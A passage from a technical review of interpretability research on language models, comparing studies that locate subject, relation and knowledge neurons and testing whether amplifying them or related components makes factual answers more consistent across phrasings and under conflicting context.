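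Outside the Qwen family, the neurons were much less stable. Yona and colleagues measured how often an altered name led to exactly the same top neuron, with ten attempts for each kind of change. The rate was 50% in Llama-3.1-8B, 40% in Mistral-7B and 30% in both OLMo-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. In Qwen3-8B, most variants of Obama's name led to closely related neurons in early layers, though the match was less clean than in Qwen2.5-7B. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the search yet, so all these comparisons come from the group that proposed it.

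### Troy and Helen of Troy

Yona and colleagues conclude from the altered names that the neurons provide access to a subject's identity. Their map of the 200 entities contains some evidence against this, because three pairs of entities share a top neuron and both names in each pair end in the same word. The table compares these pairs with three similar pairs that have different top neurons.

| Pair | Same last word | Same top neuron |
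|---|---|---|
| Madrid, Atlético de Madrid | Yes | Yes |
| Troy, Helen of Troy | Yes | Yes |
| Japan, Empire of Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Mexico, New Mexico | Yes | No |
| New York, New York City | No | No |
| Jesus, Jesus in Islam | No | No |

A neuron for a country's identity could respond to both Japan and the Empire of Japan, which are arguably the same country at different times. Shared identity doesn't explain why a neuron would respond to both Troy, a city, and Helen of Troy, a woman, or to both Madrid and one of its football clubs. Yona and colleagues don't discuss these pairs. The most likely explanation, inferred from their method, is that they read activations at the last token of the name, where an early layer's vector for "Troy" may still be much the same whether or not "Helen of" comes before it.

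The last two rows of the table make it less likely that the sharing comes from an association in meaning, even though texts often mention Helen and Troy together. New York and New York City are at least as closely associated, but their names end differently and they have different neurons.

The last word of a name doesn't fully determine which neuron responds either. Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so the preceding word can matter, and the results for the FBI and Paris show that different last tokens can lead to the same neuron. The neurons seem to respond partly to a name's wording and partly to the subject's identity. The same neuron can respond to several ways of writing a name, but sometimes it also responds to two subjects whose names end alike.

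The map records only the top neuron for each entity, so Helen of Troy may have a more specific neuron further down the ranking. Yona and colleagues also suppressed the neurons to check whether the model lost facts about the subject but still recalled facts about another entity. The neuron that Helen shares with Troy passed this test for Troy but failed it for her, as one would expect if it mainly serves the city. The neuron shared by Madrid and Atlético de Madrid passed for both, so amplifying it to steady answers about the city would also amplify a neuron that the model uses for the club.

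### Neurons for a relation

A third kind of search looks for neurons tied to a question's relation rather than its subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran this search on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. For each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a landmark's country, they varied the subject and kept the relation fixed.

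| | Dai and colleagues | Yona and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the same | Fact | Subject | Relation |
| Varied | Wording | Attribute | Subject |
| Measured | Effect on the answer's probability | Strength and steadiness of activation at the name | How well activation separates the relation's prompts from others |
| Neurons selected | About 4 per fact | 1 per subject | 3,000 per relation |
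| Mostly found in | Top layers of BERT-base | Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B | Middle layers of Llama-2 |

For each relation, Liu and colleagues collected prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", and compared them with four times as many prompts about other relations. For each neuron, they averaged its output over all the tokens in each prompt, ranked the prompts by this average, and measured how high the relation's prompts ranked.

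The method scores each neuron by average precision. Suppose two prompts are about chief executives and eight are about other things. If a neuron's output is highest on the two CEO prompts, its average precision is 1. If the CEO prompts rank first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, for an average of 0.75. On a large set where one prompt in five is about chief executives, a neuron unrelated to them would score about 0.2.

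The 3,000 top neurons are a small fraction of the 835,584 candidates in the 7-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues count every output of the three weight matrices in an MLP layer as a neuron. This definition is broader than in other work on facts in this field, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with the others in the table.

Liu and colleagues set all 3,000 neurons to zero and asked about 50 other facts with the same relation, none of which shared a subject with the facts used in the search. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the subjects were new, the neurons must contribute something common to questions with the same relation. Part of this may be the wording, because a neuron that detected the word "CEO" would perfectly separate the CEO prompts from the others. But zeroing the neurons found with English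 prompts also lowered accuracy in most cases when they asked the questions in other languages, so English wording can't explain all of it.

The number of neurons that had to be zeroed to remove a kind of fact varied widely. For the constellation that a star belongs to, zeroing 50 neurons lowered accuracy from 80% to 50% in the smaller model. For a person's occupation, about 20% of the answers were still correct after 50,000 neurons were zeroed. The neurons also appear to be partly redundant. Liu and colleagues identified 103 facts that the model still got right with the top 1,000 neurons zeroed, but not with the top 3,000. Zeroing only the additional 2,000 affected 25 of these facts. The other 78 failed only when both groups were zeroed.

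Relation neurons overlap too. In the smaller model, the relations "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, although their prompts also shared many subjects. Occupation and position in a sport shared 297 neurons, with almost no subjects in common. Neurons for one relation can evidently interfere with answers about another. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons for 11 other relations, one relation at a time, accuracy on people's mothers rose in 5 cases.

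There may also be neurons for a kind of subject, such as companies or people, which are broader than neurons for one subject but narrower than neurons for a relation. Liu and colleagues looked for these with prompts such as "Lincoln has a", which name a subject without asking for a particular fact. They tested 11 kinds, again selecting 3,000 neurons for each. Zeroing these neurons greatly reduced accuracy on questions about Pokémon, superheroes and stars. In the larger model, it made little difference for people and slightly improved the answers about presidents, where all the test questions asked for dates.

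A neuron for companies in general might respond strongly and steadily to NVIDIA under every attribute, and the stability score could not distinguish it from a neuron for NVIDIA alone. A stricter search could do so with Liu and colleagues' contrast. It would compare "The founder of NVIDIA" with "The founder of Intel" and keep only the neurons whose activation separated the two companies across many attributes. Yona and colleagues compare subjects only after the search, when they suppress a neuron and check that the model still recalls facts about another entity, or activate the wrong entity's neuron as a control.

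## Amplifying neurons while the model answers ordinary questions

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether amplifying subject neurons makes answers more consistent. Researchers could ask a model for Ireland's capital in ten wordings, with and without amplifying the neuron for Ireland, and compare how often the answers agree. Yona and colleagues injected activations into subject neurons, but at a placeholder that stood in for the subject's name, whereas a user's question normally contains the name. The evidence on ordinary questions comes from experiments on other parts of the model: knowledge neurons, neurons that help a model use its prompt, attention heads, and whole MLP layers.

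### Questions that combine two facts

To answer "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?", a model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. Wang and colleagues collected 4,550 of these two-hop questions about popular subjects for *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024). They tested Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B on 1,072 questions for which all three models could state both facts when asked about each separately. A model that fails such a question contradicts its own answers to the simpler ones, so the experiment is relevant to consistency even though the two-hop question isn't a paraphrase of either simpler question.

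Wang and colleagues located the neurons for each single fact with integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had done, and found an average of 22 to 28 per fact, depending on the model. In the two-hop questions, these neurons were 8% to 13% less active on average than in the simple ones. For each question that a model had answered wrongly, the experimenters then multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor above one, which they don't specify, and checked the new answer. Their measure, the Enhance Ratio, is the share of wrong answers that became right:

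Enhance Ratio = wrong answers corrected by amplification / all wrong answers

This ratio is based on the number of changed answers, whereas Dai and colleagues measured changes in probability when they doubled the activations of neurons in BERT. As a control, Wang and colleagues amplified as many random neurons as they had found for the two facts combined.

| Neurons amplified | Mistral-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
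|---|---|---|---|
| First fact (manufacturer) | 18.19% | 19.58% | 21.24% |
| Second fact (chairperson) | 28.57% | 30.39% | 34.51% |
| Both facts | 31.05% | 34.97% | 38.05% |
| Random | 2.74% | 17.79% | 0.88% |

They conclude that more than a third of the failures occur because the model doesn't retrieve the facts. That is about the average of the "both facts" row, but it doesn't account for the control. In LLaMA2-7B, amplifying random neurons corrected half as many answers as amplifying the right ones. Subtracting the random result leaves improvements of 28, 17 and 37 percentage points for the three models, or about 28 on average.

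The second fact has a more serious problem. The experimenters chose its neurons because they raised the probability of "Mary Barra", which is also the correct answer to the two-hop question. Amplifying them could therefore push the model towards that name whether or not it had failed to recall anything. The first fact gives a cleaner test, because the experimenters chose its neurons for "General Motors". Amplifying these neurons still corrected about a fifth of the wrong answers. This was far more than random neurons corrected in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, but hardly more in LLaMA2-7B.

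Wang and colleagues checked whether the neurons merely promote a word, but only for one fact, (France, capital, Paris). They measured the activation of that fact's neurons on sentences that all end in "Paris". The average was about 2.0 to 2.3 for sentences about France's capital, and 1.1 to 1.8 for sentences describing the Louvre, the Eiffel Tower or something else about the city. The neurons therefore respond to the fact to some extent, but they kept more than half of their activation when only the word was the same.

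This search, like Dai and colleagues', requires the correct answer, and a system that already has the answer doesn't need to amplify anything. A search for subject neurons requires only the subject's name, but two-hop questions can omit that name. The question about the Holden Caprice never mentions General Motors, so a system that looked for names in the prompt would amplify the neuron for the car but not the one for the company.

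The ratios also don't show how much overall accuracy would rise, because Wang and colleagues amplified neurons only for questions that the model had answered wrongly. LLaMA3-8B originally answered 69% of the questions correctly. Correcting 38% of the rest would add about 12 percentage points, but that gain would disappear if amplification also made 17% of the correct answers wrong. The paper also lists accuracy gains of 15.1, 15.3 and 8.0 points for the three models, which don't match the 11.2, 18.4 and 11.8 points that its ratios imply.

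Turning the neurons off had a larger effect than amplifying them. Setting both facts' neurons to zero made between 64% and 92% of the correct answers wrong, compared with 4% to 26% for random neurons. The models evidently depended on these neurons, but amplifying them corrected only a minority of the wrong answers. Some correct answers may not have required both facts. Between 28% and 44% of the correct answers came without clear activation of both facts' neurons, by Wang and colleagues' threshold, perhaps because the model had learned a direct association between the words in the question and the answer.

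When the experimenters told the models to reason step by step and also amplified the neurons for both facts, the Enhance Ratio rose to between 53% and 56%. The random control also rose, from 0.88% to 23.97% in LLaMA3-8B, so amplification's lead over the control in that model shrank from 37 points to 31. Reasoning also increased recall without any intervention. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the neurons for both facts were 1% to 17% more active than in the simple questions. Amplification would therefore have to improve on a well-written prompt, which needs no access to the model's neurons.

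### When the prompt contradicts what the model has stored

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and puts them in the prompt before the model answers. Amplifying stored knowledge in these systems can cause errors when the documents are more current than the model. Stronger recall of Dublin should help if a document wrongly calls Cork the capital of Ireland, but if General Motors has appointed a new chairperson since the model's training, stronger recall of Mary Barra would make the model reject a correct update. A model that always ignored its documents would give very consistent answers, but many of them would be out of date.

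A false sentence in the prompt can increase a model's recall of the fact it contradicts, even when no neurons are amplified. Wang and colleagues placed a false sentence before each two-hop question, such as one giving Atlanta as George Eliot's place of death. The neurons for the contradicted fact became more active than after an unrelated sentence. The experimenters measured only activation, so the result doesn't show that the models relied on the false sentences less often.

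A few neurons seem to make a model less likely to copy its prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, studied "entropy neurons", which affect a model's confidence more than which token it ranks highest. They gave the model Phi-1.5 prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is", then replaced the activations of 12 of these neurons with their averages. This changed the answer to this prompt from "English" to "Japanese". But only 0.4% of answers that had come from memory switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.2% when they did the same to random neurons. Among answers that had matched neither memory nor the prompt, 2.5% switched to the prompt's version, compared with 0.3% for random neurons.

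### Strengthening the neurons that use the prompt

Other researchers amplify neurons to make a model follow its documents more closely, which is the opposite of strengthening its memory. *IRCAN* (2024) uses attribution to find "context-aware" neurons, which contribute to the answer when the model has a relevant text, and increases their weight. *SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026) refines this method for prompts that mix useful and useless documents. Both methods use the same few neurons for every question, whatever its subject.

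SCoNE first records a neuron's activation on the question alone, v₀, and on the question with its documents, v₁. It then applies integrated gradients to the path between them:

Attr = (v₁ − v₀) ∫₀¹ [∂P(answer)/∂v] dα, where v = v₀ + α(v₁ − v₀)

If the documents raise an activation from 1 to 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.05 on average to the probability of the correct answer, the attribution is 0.10. A neuron that reacts to any document could score well, so Kim and Park also calculate how far the neuron's attribution on each question differs from its average over the previous three questions. For each of 100 training questions, they rank the neurons by both measures and keep those in the top 50 of both lists. They then select the five neurons kept most often and multiply their weights by seven.

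On seven sets of questions, this raised average accuracy by 3.75 percentage points in Llama-3-8B and by 0.95 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The choice of neurons mattered in Llama-3-8B. Amplifying five random neurons sevenfold left accuracy on three of the sets at about 54.4%, almost the same as without amplification, while SCoNE reached 58.6%.

The scoring may exaggerate the gain, however, because it counts any output that contains the right words as correct. When Kim and Park had GPT-5-mini judge the answers to the same three sets instead, the average gain fell from 4.1 points to 1.6.

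They also separated questions with the answer in at least one retrieved document from those with the answer in none. In the second group, accuracy rose on two of the three sets, from 4.4% to 6.8% and from 15.2% to 19.6%, and fell slightly on the third. It should have fallen on all three if the five neurons simply made the model rely on its documents, so the model could still answer some questions from memory when the documents didn't help. But a document without the answer isn't necessarily false, so this comparison doesn't show how SCoNE would handle a document stating that Cork is the capital of Ireland.

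The choice of the five neurons also depended on the number of training questions. Using 1,000 questions instead of 100 changed two of the five and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, from 52.3% to 50.3%. This was still above the unmodified model's 46.6%.

### Pushing a model either way

*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) presents a method that can make a model rely on either its memory or the prompt. The method intervenes on attention heads instead of neurons, but the paper's experiments show why the same intervention can have opposite effects on different prompts.

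The researchers asked questions about capitals, authors, official languages and similar facts in three conditions: without misleading text, after one false sentence, and after a persuasive false paragraph. In the Gemma model, they ranked attention heads by how much switching each one off raised the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained a false sentence. When the prompt contained a persuasive paragraph instead, switching off two of the top four heads lowered that probability, so a label such as "memory head" may apply to only one kind of prompt.

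Combining too many helpful interventions could also reduce their benefit. With a persuasive paragraph in the prompt, the correct answer had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li, Chen and Tong attribute this to the way every change in an early layer alters the input to later layers. A system that amplified several subject neurons at once could have the same problem, because each neuron's effect would depend on the others.

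Their method, Just Run Twice (JuICE), is designed to avoid this. It first searches for heads that have the desired effect in every type of conflict, which needs only four examples. The model then processes each prompt twice. The first run records the outputs of the selected heads, and the second adds scaled copies of them to the same heads. The adjustments therefore come from an undisturbed run.

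| Average accuracy, favouring memory | No misleading text | False sentence | Persuasive false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unmodified | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Gemma with JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, unmodified | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama-2-7B with JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

With JuICE, Llama-2-7B answered about as well after a persuasive falsehood as it did with no misleading text. This is strong evidence that the model still stores the answer even when it almost never gives it. Gemma's accuracy after a persuasive paragraph was 73.4% with JuICE, but 52.7% with a variant that ran the model only once.

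JuICE can also make a model favour the prompt over its memory. On five sets of questions where the prompt's answer counted as correct, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% in Llama-2-7B. But someone has to decide beforehand which source the model should favour. A system set to favour memory would presumably resist a true update about General Motors as firmly as a false claim about Ireland.

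The heads that JuICE selected on questions about capitals also worked for books, companies and athletes. If a few general components can restore stored answers across topics, a table of neurons for individual subjects would need some other advantage, such as making it possible to change answers about one subject without affecting the others.

### Letting the strength vary

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, object to all neuron-level methods. They argue that locating knowledge in individual neurons is brittle, because each fact is spread across many neurons and the selected set changes with the attribution method and the question. They also object to interventions of fixed strength, because the right strength depends on what the model is processing at that moment.

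SPARK therefore adjusts the output of every MLP layer, with a separate factor for each layer and token:

α = 2σ(w · h + b)

Here **h** is the vector that enters the layer, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and **w** and b are the only parameters that change during training. When the expression in brackets is 0, α is 1 and the layer works normally. A value of 1 in the brackets gives an α of about 1.46, which amplifies the layer's output, and a value of −1 gives about 0.54, which weakens it.

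In some training questions the model's own answer is wrong and the document is right, and in others the model is right and the document is misleading. Training rewards the correct answer in both cases. To determine a model's own answer, Li, Huang and colleagues asked each question five times without documents and dropped it if fewer than three of the answers agreed. This makes the training data more reliable, but it also removes many of the questions the model answers inconsistently, which matter most here.

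The next table combines results from *SCoNE* and *SPARK*. The Qwen-3 rows use different sets of questions and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and measure | Documents only | IRCAN | SCoNE | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, accuracy | 55.14 | 57.00 | 58.89 | – |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy | 54.79 | 54.74 | 55.74 | – |
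| Qwen-3-1.7B, F1 | 56.02 | 45.09 | – | 66.96 |
| Qwen-3-8B, F1 | 75.08 | 74.14 | – | 75.94 |

IRCAN helped one model, made almost no difference to two, and seriously damaged the smallest. These figures come from researchers presenting rival methods, who may not have tuned IRCAN as carefully as their own. *IRCAN* itself reports reliable improvements on conflict tasks and no loss of general ability. Still, the uneven results suggest that neuron amplification does not transfer easily between models.

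SPARK's large gain in the smallest model may not depend entirely on rewarding correct answers, because the training also rewards answers in the required format. On three sets of questions, the unmodified model averaged 59.9, a version rewarded only for format averaged 65.2, and SPARK averaged 69.1. More than half of the improvement on these sets therefore came without any reward for correct answers.

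Another variant, more relevant to neuron amplification, learned one fixed factor per layer regardless of the input. It averaged 60.2, barely better than the unmodified model. Almost all of the benefit in these experiments depended on varying the strength from token to token. However, SCoNE's improvement with a fixed factor of seven shows that a constant can sometimes work, at least for a few well-chosen neurons.

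### What a working procedure would need

A system that amplified subject neurons would first have to recognise the subject. This is easy when the question names Ireland, but harder when it says "the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice" or uses an ambiguous name like "Saw". For indirect questions, the system could amplify the company's neurons only after the model had named the company in its reasoning. Nobody seems to have tried this with subject neurons.

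Looking up the neurons should take relatively little compute. Wang and colleagues needed 96 hours of GPU time per model to locate their knowledge neurons, but the search for subject neurons is simpler, so a developer could build a table matching names to neurons in advance. Each model would need its own table, and the table's usefulness would depend on whether the same neurons respond to every wording. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) treats the idea of fixed neurons for each fact as an oversimplification and proposes a consistency-aware method for editing neurons.

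Choosing a strength would take experiments on each model. When Kim and Park amplified five neurons by a factor of three, accuracy on one set of science questions fell slightly below that of the unmodified model, while factors of five and seven raised it. With 15 neurons, a factor of five was better than seven on two of three sets, so the best strength depends on how many neurons are amplified together. Amplifying subject neurons carries a further risk, because a strong signal for Ireland could favour "euro" over "Dublin". These experiments did not test for this because none of them amplified a subject neuron.

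Deciding when to intervene is probably the hardest part. The system would need some sign that the stored fact is correct and the model is about to miss it. Li, Huang and colleagues found neurons whose activity differed between cases where the model's memory was right and cases where the document was right. In Qwen-3-1.7B, these made up 61.7% of the neurons in late layers but only 0.8% in early ones. The clearest subject neurons, found in Qwen2.5-7B, are in the first six layers, so the signal would appear only after those layers had run. A system could instead run the model twice, as JuICE does, and use the first run to decide whether to amplify anything in the second. This would roughly double the computation needed to process the prompt.

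Signs that the model is about to make an error might also trigger amplification. *H-Neurons* (2025) deals with neurons tied to a model's errors rather than to any subject. Their activation could perhaps indicate that an answer is doubtful, but it would not show which subject's neuron to amplify or whether the document or the model's memory was right.

Finally, the system would have to leave other answers unchanged. SCoNE lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and by 1.6 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. SPARK lowered Qwen-3-1.7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, by 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 for ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. For subject neurons, it is more important to check answers about related subjects. Amplifying the neuron for Madrid should not change answers about Atlético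 de Madrid, which shares that neuron, and the model should still give the right facts about both cities when asked to compare Dublin with Paris.

A convincing test would combine these checks with a measure of consistency. The model would answer questions about several attributes of each subject, in several wordings, with the subject's neuron, a random neuron, or another subject's neuron amplified. Researchers would measure how often the answers agreed and the share of facts the model got right in every wording, using Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning on paraphrases as the baseline for that share. They should also include correct updates in some prompts to check that the amplified model changes its answer.

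## Whether the same neurons serve every phrasing and language

A developer who amplifies a fixed set of neurons assumes that the model uses the same ones however the user words the question. If the model uses different neurons to complete "The capital of Ireland is" and "The city that serves as Ireland's capital is", amplifying those found for the first wording may have little effect on the second. Dai and colleagues' search could not reveal this problem, because its paraphrase filter discarded neurons that mattered for only some wordings.

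### How far the neurons overlap

The experiments in *Knowledge Localization* measured what that filter removes. The researchers took 27,610 facts, with about nine phrasings for each relation, and searched for knowledge neurons separately for every phrasing. They tested GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B, and gave each fact an overlap score:

overlap = neurons found for more than one phrasing / neurons found for any phrasing

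Suppose the search finds neurons A, B and C for one phrasing about Ireland's capital, A, B and D for a second, and A, E and F for a third. Two of the six neurons, A and B, occur more than once, so the score is 0.33. A stricter version would count only neurons that occur every time, which here means only A, and give 0.17. The researchers chose the looser version to allow for errors in the search.

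They counted a fact as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. They repeated the analysis with two other search methods to check that the results didn't depend on the first.

| Model | Facts below 0.1, Dai and colleagues' search | Facts below 0.1 with all three searches | Average score of the other facts, Dai and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60% | 55% | 0.21 |
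| LLaMA3-8B | 84% | 77% | 0.16 |

Even the facts that passed had little overlap. In LLaMA3-8B, about five in six of their neurons turned up for only one phrasing.

The score is a weak test for subject neurons because it barely distinguishes a neuron that serves every phrasing from one that serves only two. Suppose each of nine phrasings has four neurons, one shared by all nine phrasings and three found in no other. The search finds 28 different neurons, only one of them more than once, so the score is 1/28, or 0.036, and the fact falls below the threshold despite its constant neuron. If that neuron had served just two phrasings, the score would be 1/35, or 0.029. Facts below the threshold averaged 0.03 to 0.04, so whether they have one constant neuron or none can't be determined from these scores alone.

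An erasing experiment gives better evidence. For each fact, the researchers zeroed the weights of the neurons found for one phrasing, then tested whether the model had lost the answer under that phrasing and under the others. In GPT-2, erasure scored 0.50 on the original phrasing of low-overlap facts but only 0.09 on the other phrasings. For facts above the threshold, it scored 0.55 on the original phrasing and 0.47 on the others. If the model needed the same neuron for every phrasing of a low-overlap fact, erasing that neuron should have damaged its answers to the other phrasings too.

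### Neurons for a fact or for a question

From these results, *Knowledge Localization* concludes that for most facts, the neurons depend more on how the question is phrased than on the fact itself, which it calls "query localization". To test this, the researchers suppressed or enhanced groups of neurons while the model answered one phrasing of a question. They compared the effects of changing the neurons found for that phrasing, those found for its paraphrases, and random neurons.

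For low-overlap facts, a phrasing's own neurons changed the probability of the answer considerably more than its paraphrases' neurons did. One comparison used only the neurons common to all the paraphrases, which partly guaranteed this result because facts selected for low overlap have few or no such neurons. The comparison with every neuron found for any paraphrase is more convincing, because this larger group still had a smaller effect.

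The result counts against amplifying neurons, but it may not apply to setting a neuron's activation to a chosen value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 under one phrasing and 0.1 under another. Doubling gives 6 and 0.2, so the second phrasing hardly benefits. Setting the activation to 3 in both cases would have a much larger effect on the second. If the experiment enhanced neurons by multiplying their activations, as Dai and colleagues did, it doesn't show what effect the paraphrases' neurons could have when forced to be active.

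Attention seems to determine which neurons become active. For each attention head, the researchers summed the attention each position received and selected the positions with high totals. Suppressing attention to these positions lowered the answer's probability and the activation of the knowledge neurons for the phrasing being tested. The activation of the paraphrases' neurons and of random neurons changed little. Enhancing the same attention affected the answer much less, which the researchers attribute to saturation, since the model had already selected its neurons.

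They conclude that attention selects the neurons for each question. A simpler possibility is that attention supplies the information that an MLP neuron detects, so blocking the most important words should reduce the activation of whichever neurons were responding to them. In either case, the neurons near the answer depend on the information attention has brought there from the rest of the question, which a fixed list of neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) would ignore.

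### Choosing neurons that stay steady

The researchers then looked for neurons that work under many phrasings. For each neuron, they took its activation scores under all the phrasings of a fact and combined their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

consistency-aware score = 0.7μ − 0.3σ

They selected every neuron that scored more than 0.3 times the highest score. Consider two invented neurons with three phrasings:

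| Scores under the three phrasings | Mean | Standard deviation | Consistency-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The steady neuron ranks higher, although both neurons have the same mean. The cut-off would be 0.105, so the uneven neuron would also pass. More phrasings make the test stricter. With nine phrasings, a neuron active under only one has a negative score, however strong it is.

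Yona and colleagues' stability score also rewards a high and steady response. Subtracting the variation instead of dividing by it prevents weak neurons with nearly equal values from scoring extremely high.

The researchers tested their selection by erasing and rewriting weights. These are the results of erasure for low-overlap facts in LLaMA3-8B, where higher is better in the first three columns:

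| Neurons erased | Original phrasing | Other phrasings | Unrelated questions | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any phrasing | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Consistency-aware selection | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Erasing every neuron found for any phrasing affected the model's answers to paraphrases but badly damaged the model. The consistency-aware selection achieved three quarters of that effect on the paraphrases with much less damage. When the researchers replaced a fact instead of erasing it, editing this selection scored 0.29 on other phrasings, compared with 0.08 for one phrasing's neurons and 0.33 for every neuron found. It raised perplexity by 14%, while editing every neuron found raised it by 93%.

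So some neurons serve several phrasings, and a search can find them. Still, a score of 0.30 means erasure usually left the answer intact under other wordings. The experiment also didn't amplify the selected neurons, so it is only indirect evidence that they could make answers more consistent. A developer could adapt the formula to subject neurons by varying both the attribute and the wording.

### When separate sets can express one fact

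Low overlap would matter less if a model had several sets of neurons that could each produce "Dublin". Largely the same group investigated such sets in *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) and called them "degenerate", a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. By their definition, activating any one set gives the answer nearly the same probability as activating them all, and suppressing every set makes the model unable to express the fact.

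To find the sets, they started with a fact's knowledge neurons and grouped those with strong connections. Neurons in adjacent layers count as close if the weight between them is large. The search gradually raises the maximum distance at which neurons can join a group. It then keeps groups that persist over a wide range of distances and give the correct answer a high enough probability when active.

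In GPT-2, suppressing only some of a fact's neuron sets lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with four sets, the figures were 12% and 92%. When Chen and colleagues grouped the neurons with a standard clustering method instead, the averages were 34.4% and 38.9%, so suppressing more neurons alone does not explain the large gap. Part of the gap may come from the selection, which kept only sets that already passed a test of expressing the fact.

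Because of redundancy, suppressing one set of neurons can make it look unimportant when another set has taken over, as in Liu and colleagues' test of relation neurons. Activating one set should be enough to produce the answer, but it may add little if another set already produces it. Activation would therefore help mainly on questions where every set is too weak.

Chen and colleagues damaged the wording of questions by replacing or deleting a token or adding a special character, and kept the questions that the model then answered wrongly. Doubling the activations of the degenerate neurons corrected more of these answers than doubling those of ordinary knowledge neurons or random neurons. This is one of the closest published experiments to using amplification for consistency, since the original and damaged questions are about the same fact.

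But as in the experiment on two-hop questions, the search had used the correct answer, so doubling the neurons may just have promoted that answer. A fact-checking test suggests how much using the correct answer to find neurons helps. GPT-2 scored 0.67 on a measure that combines precision and recall when the neurons were located from the true answers, and 0.51 when they were gathered from other facts with the same relation. In LLaMA2-7B, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

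The suppression test also doesn't show whether different phrasings of a fact rely on different sets of the knowledge neurons located for it. If they do, forcing any one set to be active might make the answers consistent across phrasings. But in *Knowledge Localization*, the neurons for paraphrases had a weaker effect, which suggests that a set located for one wording may not work as well under another.

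### Steady neurons that don't decide the answer

A neuron can also matter in every context without controlling the model's output, as with the plural neuron that Niu and colleagues found in BERT. They placed each of 283 combinations of determiner and noun, such as "those horses", in 1,000 sentences and reran Dai and colleagues' search for each combination. The plural neuron passed the filter for every combination with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that".

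Few of the facts in the overlap experiment had neurons that served every phrasing. Editing such neurons rarely changed BERT's choice of word, so finding them is usually not enough to control the model's answer.

The grammar neurons were also in the same top layers as the neurons for facts. Passing this search therefore does not prove that a neuron holds factual knowledge, although the patterns of word use it stores could still help express facts.

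Niu and colleagues also tested ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that rewrites MLP weights to replace one fact. Unlike editing knowledge neurons, ROME nearly always changes the answer to the edited question. They then tested whether the new fact also held when expressed in other forms.

One test was for symmetry. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". The other test was for synonymy. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. A larger synonymy test changed people's fields of work and checked whether their occupations changed to match, so that someone moved from philosophy to linguistics should become a linguist.

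| Model | Edited relation | Success on the edited question | Success on the related form |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Field of work | 99.8% | 52.4% (synonym) |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital of | 96.4% | 23.7% (symmetry) |
| GPT-2 XL | Capital | 99.8% | 25.2% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 | Field of work | 100% | 58.4% (synonym) |
| LLaMA-2 | Capital of | 100% | 33.4% (symmetry) |
| LLaMA-2 | Capital | 100% | 33.6% (symmetry) |

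The synonym results are more worrying for consistency, because the subject stays the same and the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The symmetry test is harder to pass, since an edit tied to "Canada" has little chance of affecting a prompt that mentions only Rome. Amplifying a neuron for Canada would have the same limit, because the system would have no reason to activate it when the question names only Rome.

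The figures for ROME show that near-perfect success on one wording is weak evidence of success on others. They don't predict how well amplification would work, because ROME writes a new association into the weights, while amplification strengthens something the model has already learned. A learned fact may be connected to more forms of a question than an edit is.

### What this means for subject neurons

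Defenders of subject neurons could reply that these experiments studied a different kind of neuron, since the search for subject neurons selects those that respond consistently to a name rather than those that affect one answer. The findings could both be correct if an early neuron identified Ireland every time while different later neurons produced "Dublin" depending on the wording.

The evidence supports this reply on activation, at least in Qwen2.5-7B. But part of the stability is automatic, because words after the name can't affect the activation at the name. The stability search also varied the words before the name only within a single template. The top neurons were much less stable in models outside the Qwen family.

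It is harder to tell whether a neuron that activates consistently also has a consistent effect. The model could produce the same signal at "Ireland" each time but use it in one phrasing and not another. This is plausible because attention appears to help select later neurons, and the plural neuron shows that a neuron can activate regularly without controlling the output.

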